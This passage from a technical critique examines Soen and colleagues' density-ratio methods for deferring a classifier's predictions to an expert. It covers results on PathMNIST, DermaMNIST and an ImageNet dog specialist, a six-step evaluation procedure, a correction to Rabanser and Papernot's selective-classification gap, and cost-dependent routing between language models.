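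Some of Soen and colleagues' more specific statements are too strong. They write that their approach comes first or second on corrupted data, but on the PathMNIST specialist the better DR version came third or fourth at four of the seven rates. They also write that it consistently beats the confidence and two-stage rules, except that the two-stage rule does well on PathMNIST at deferral rates below about 30%. The tables confirm that exception, but on the PathMNIST specialist the confidence rule also beat both DR versions at four of the seven rates, by up to 0.3 points. The comparison may also understate how well the two-stage method performs, because they trained it once, at a cost of 0.05, and moved the threshold, whereas the method normally trains a new rule for each cost. However, an earlier version of their paper reports that moving the threshold worked better in their tests.

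Many of the gaps between rules are too small to matter. The reported spreads come from retraining each rule with 11 random seeds while keeping the model, the expert and the test images the same, so they don't include the variation from new test images. DermaMNIST has 2,005 test images, so a gap of 0.1 percentage points is a difference of about two images.

The comparison also depends on how accuracy is measured. When Soen and colleagues counted an answer as right if the true label was among the top five predictions, the two-stage rule did much better on CIFAR-100, even against a DR rule trained for that measure.

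### A dog specialist on ImageNet

In a larger test on ImageNet, the model was a MobileNetV2 with an accuracy of 67.57%. The expert was an EfficientNet-B0 trained on all the dog images and on 100%, 4% or 2% of the rest, with an overall accuracy of 70.79%, 43.07% or 34.10% respectively. The DR column uses squared loss and equal temperatures, as before.

| Non-dog images used | Deferral rate | Random | Confidence | Difference | Expert confidence | DR |
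|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 68.38 | 70.01 | 70.17 | 70.36 | 70.17 |
| 100% | 50% | 69.18 | 70.92 | 71.01 | 71.01 | 70.96 |
| 4% | 25% | 61.45 | 63.69 | 66.12 | 65.25 | 66.46 |
| 4% | 50% | 55.32 | 56.87 | 61.23 | 59.49 | 61.61 |
| 2% | 25% | 59.20 | 62.94 | 65.42 | 64.79 | 65.93 |
| 2% | 50% | 50.84 | 54.44 | 58.57 | 57.48 | 59.18 |

With the specialists, the DR rule beat difference regression by 0.3 to 0.6 points, about as much as the regression's results varied between seeds. Both did much better than the confidence rule.

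But every figure for the two specialists is below 67.57%, the model's accuracy without deferral. The lowest deferral rate Soen and colleagues report is 25%, and dogs make up only about 12% of ImageNet's classes, so even a rule that found every dog would have to defer many other images too. That share and their separate figures for non-dog images imply that the 4% specialist is right on about 78% of dogs and the model on about 71%. Deferring only the dogs to that specialist would raise the system's accuracy to about 68.5%. The table therefore shows which rule loses the least accuracy when it has to defer too many images, not whether any rule can pick out the dogs.

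The version with the exact guarantee, which uses LSIF as the training loss, the true zero-one task loss and unequal temperatures, did worse. With the generalist expert, a model temperature of 0.5 and an expert temperature of 0.1, its accuracy at a 50% deferral rate was 68.49%, below the 69.18% of random deferral.

The likely reason is that the guarantee holds at only one cut-off, which here corresponds to a cost of about 0.16. The joint ratio is 1 for an image that the model and the expert both always get right, and about 1.14 for one that both get right half the time. Beyond the correct cut-off, the rule therefore starts to defer easy images on which the expert cannot improve. Soen and colleagues conclude that departing from the theory can improve results when data are limited.

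The training loss also mattered more than the theory suggests. With unlimited data, squared loss, LSIF, KLIEP and logistic loss should all give the same deferral curve when the task loss is zero-one and the temperature is near zero. On the small images, squared loss did best. Logistic loss, the usual default for estimating density ratios, was the poorest choice because it did consistently worse and its results varied enormously between seeds. Soen and colleagues point out that a logistic scorer outputs the logarithm of the ratio, so a small change in score can mean a large change in the ratio.

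### Evaluating a deferral rule

The ImageNet results suggest comparing a rule with more than random deferral. A full evaluation has six steps.

1. Collect labelled examples with the expert's answers, none of them from the model's training set. Split them into one part for training the rule, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test.
2. Plot the system's accuracy on the test part against the deferral rate, from 0% to 100%.
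3. Add the curves for random deferral, perfect deferral and a confidence threshold, and a horizontal line for the better of the model and the expert alone.
4. Choose the threshold on the second part of the data, and check the accuracy and the deferral rate it gives on the third.
5. Repeat the comparison for important subgroups, such as age bands or types of lesion.
6. Retest whenever the inputs, the model or the expert change.

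When accuracy is plotted against the deferral rate, random deferral gives a straight line from the model's accuracy to the expert's. Perfect deferral uses the true labels to order the inputs, starting with those that only the expert gets right and ending with those that only the model gets right. Suppose the model is right on 80% of scans and the expert on 90%, with 15% that only the expert gets right and 5% that only the model does. The perfect curve climbs to 95% at a deferral rate of 15%, stays there until the rate reaches 95%, and then drops to 90%. At a rate of 15%, random deferral has an accuracy of 81.5%, so a rule with an accuracy of 88% captures about half of the possible gain over it. No real rule can be expected to reach the perfect curve, because it can't use the true labels.

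Two rules can be compared by counting the test inputs on which only one of the two systems is right. On DermaMNIST at a rate of 50%, the DR rule with soft zero-one loss was right on about 57 more images than the confidence rule. If only one system had been right on 300 images, chance would typically produce a net difference of about 17, so the 57-image gap is convincing, but the five-image gap between the DR rule and difference regression is not.

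Soen and colleagues rank the test images and defer an exact share of them, which a clinic cannot do with patients who arrive one at a time. If a clinic sets a threshold that defers 20% of 1,000 validation scans and then receives 1,000 new ones, the number deferred will vary around 200 with a standard deviation of about 18, even without distribution shift.

After a shift, new unlabelled inputs are enough to reset the deferral rate, but checking that the rule still defers the right inputs also requires new labels and new answers from the expert. Goel and colleagues need only unlabelled data from a new environment, but their learner stops without handing over to an expert. If a different expert takes over, the previous expert's answers may no longer be relevant to the deferral rule, whereas a confidence threshold never depended on them.

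### Finding the cause of a shortfall

When a rule falls well short of the ideal curve, the remedy depends on the cause. For rejection, suppose a model's overall accuracy is a. A perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy at any coverage up to a. At higher coverage, the accuracy would be a divided by the coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal and the actual accuracy the selective-classification gap. They bound it by the sum of five terms, for label noise, a weak model, poor ranking, limited data, and a remainder that covers optimisation error and shift.

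Their formula for the weak-model term does not match its description, because the formula gives zero for every positive prediction, including wrong ones. The natural correction is to subtract the accuracy of the model's prediction from the accuracy of the best possible prediction. The first two terms then add up to the error rate on the inputs the model keeps. That error rate already includes the harm from keeping the wrong inputs, so adding the ranking term counts this harm twice.

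An exact split of the accuracy gap into two parts is easier to use. Suppose a model is right on 95% of one half of its scans and 65% of the other half. At 50% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100%, and the best possible ranking keeps only the first half and gives 95%. If 70% of the scans the rule keeps come from the first half and 30% from the second, its accuracy is 86%. Poor ranking causes 9 points of the 14-point gap. The other 5 come from noisy labels or the model's errors, and no change to the rule can remove them.

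The next table pairs each cause with a test and with the remedy that Rabanser and Papernot suggest.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Ask several readers to relabel a sample | Repeated labels, or a loss that tolerates noise |
| Weak model | Compare it with a larger one | A larger model, or training on a larger model's outputs |
| Poor ranking | Refit the rule with richer inputs | Scores that use the model's internal features, or several models |
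| Limited data | Repeat the evaluation on resampled data | A larger validation set |
| Shift | Compare results on old and new data | Domain adaptation or importance weighting |

For deferral, the benchmark is perfect deferral instead of the ideal curve, and a rule should rank inputs by the expert's advantage over the model. With the PathMNIST specialist, for example, difference regression reached 84.9% at a 25% deferral rate, while the expert-confidence rule reached 87.1%. Both used the same model, expert, images and input features, so the shortfall must come from how the regression ranked the images. When every learned rule falls short by a similar amount, the shared inputs are a more likely cause.

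### Human experts and language models

Soen and colleagues mention both human experts and large models as reasons to study deferral, but all the experts in their experiments are image classifiers. Their results for the density-ratio losses may not carry over to people or language models.

The main experiments used the expert's probabilities to set the weights, but human experts usually give an answer without a probability for every label. On ImageNet, Soen and colleagues also tried weights that depend only on whether each answer was right, with LSIF and equal temperatures. For the 4% specialist at a 50% deferral rate, these weights gave an accuracy of 59.30%, compared with 60.87% for the same method with probabilities. Difference regression, which never uses the expert's probabilities, reached 61.23%. It is therefore the more natural first choice for a hospital that has only its specialists'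 diagnoses, although squared loss might narrow the gap.

In routing between language models, a long request costs more to pass on than a short one, so the best rule defers x when L_h(x) − L_g(x) is at least c(x), the cost for that input. With marginal weights and a temperature of 0.5, the cut-off on w_h/w_g is 0.96 for a request that costs 0.02 and 0.67 for one that costs 0.2. A single threshold on the scores no longer works, so the router needs accurate values of the ratio, not just its ordering.
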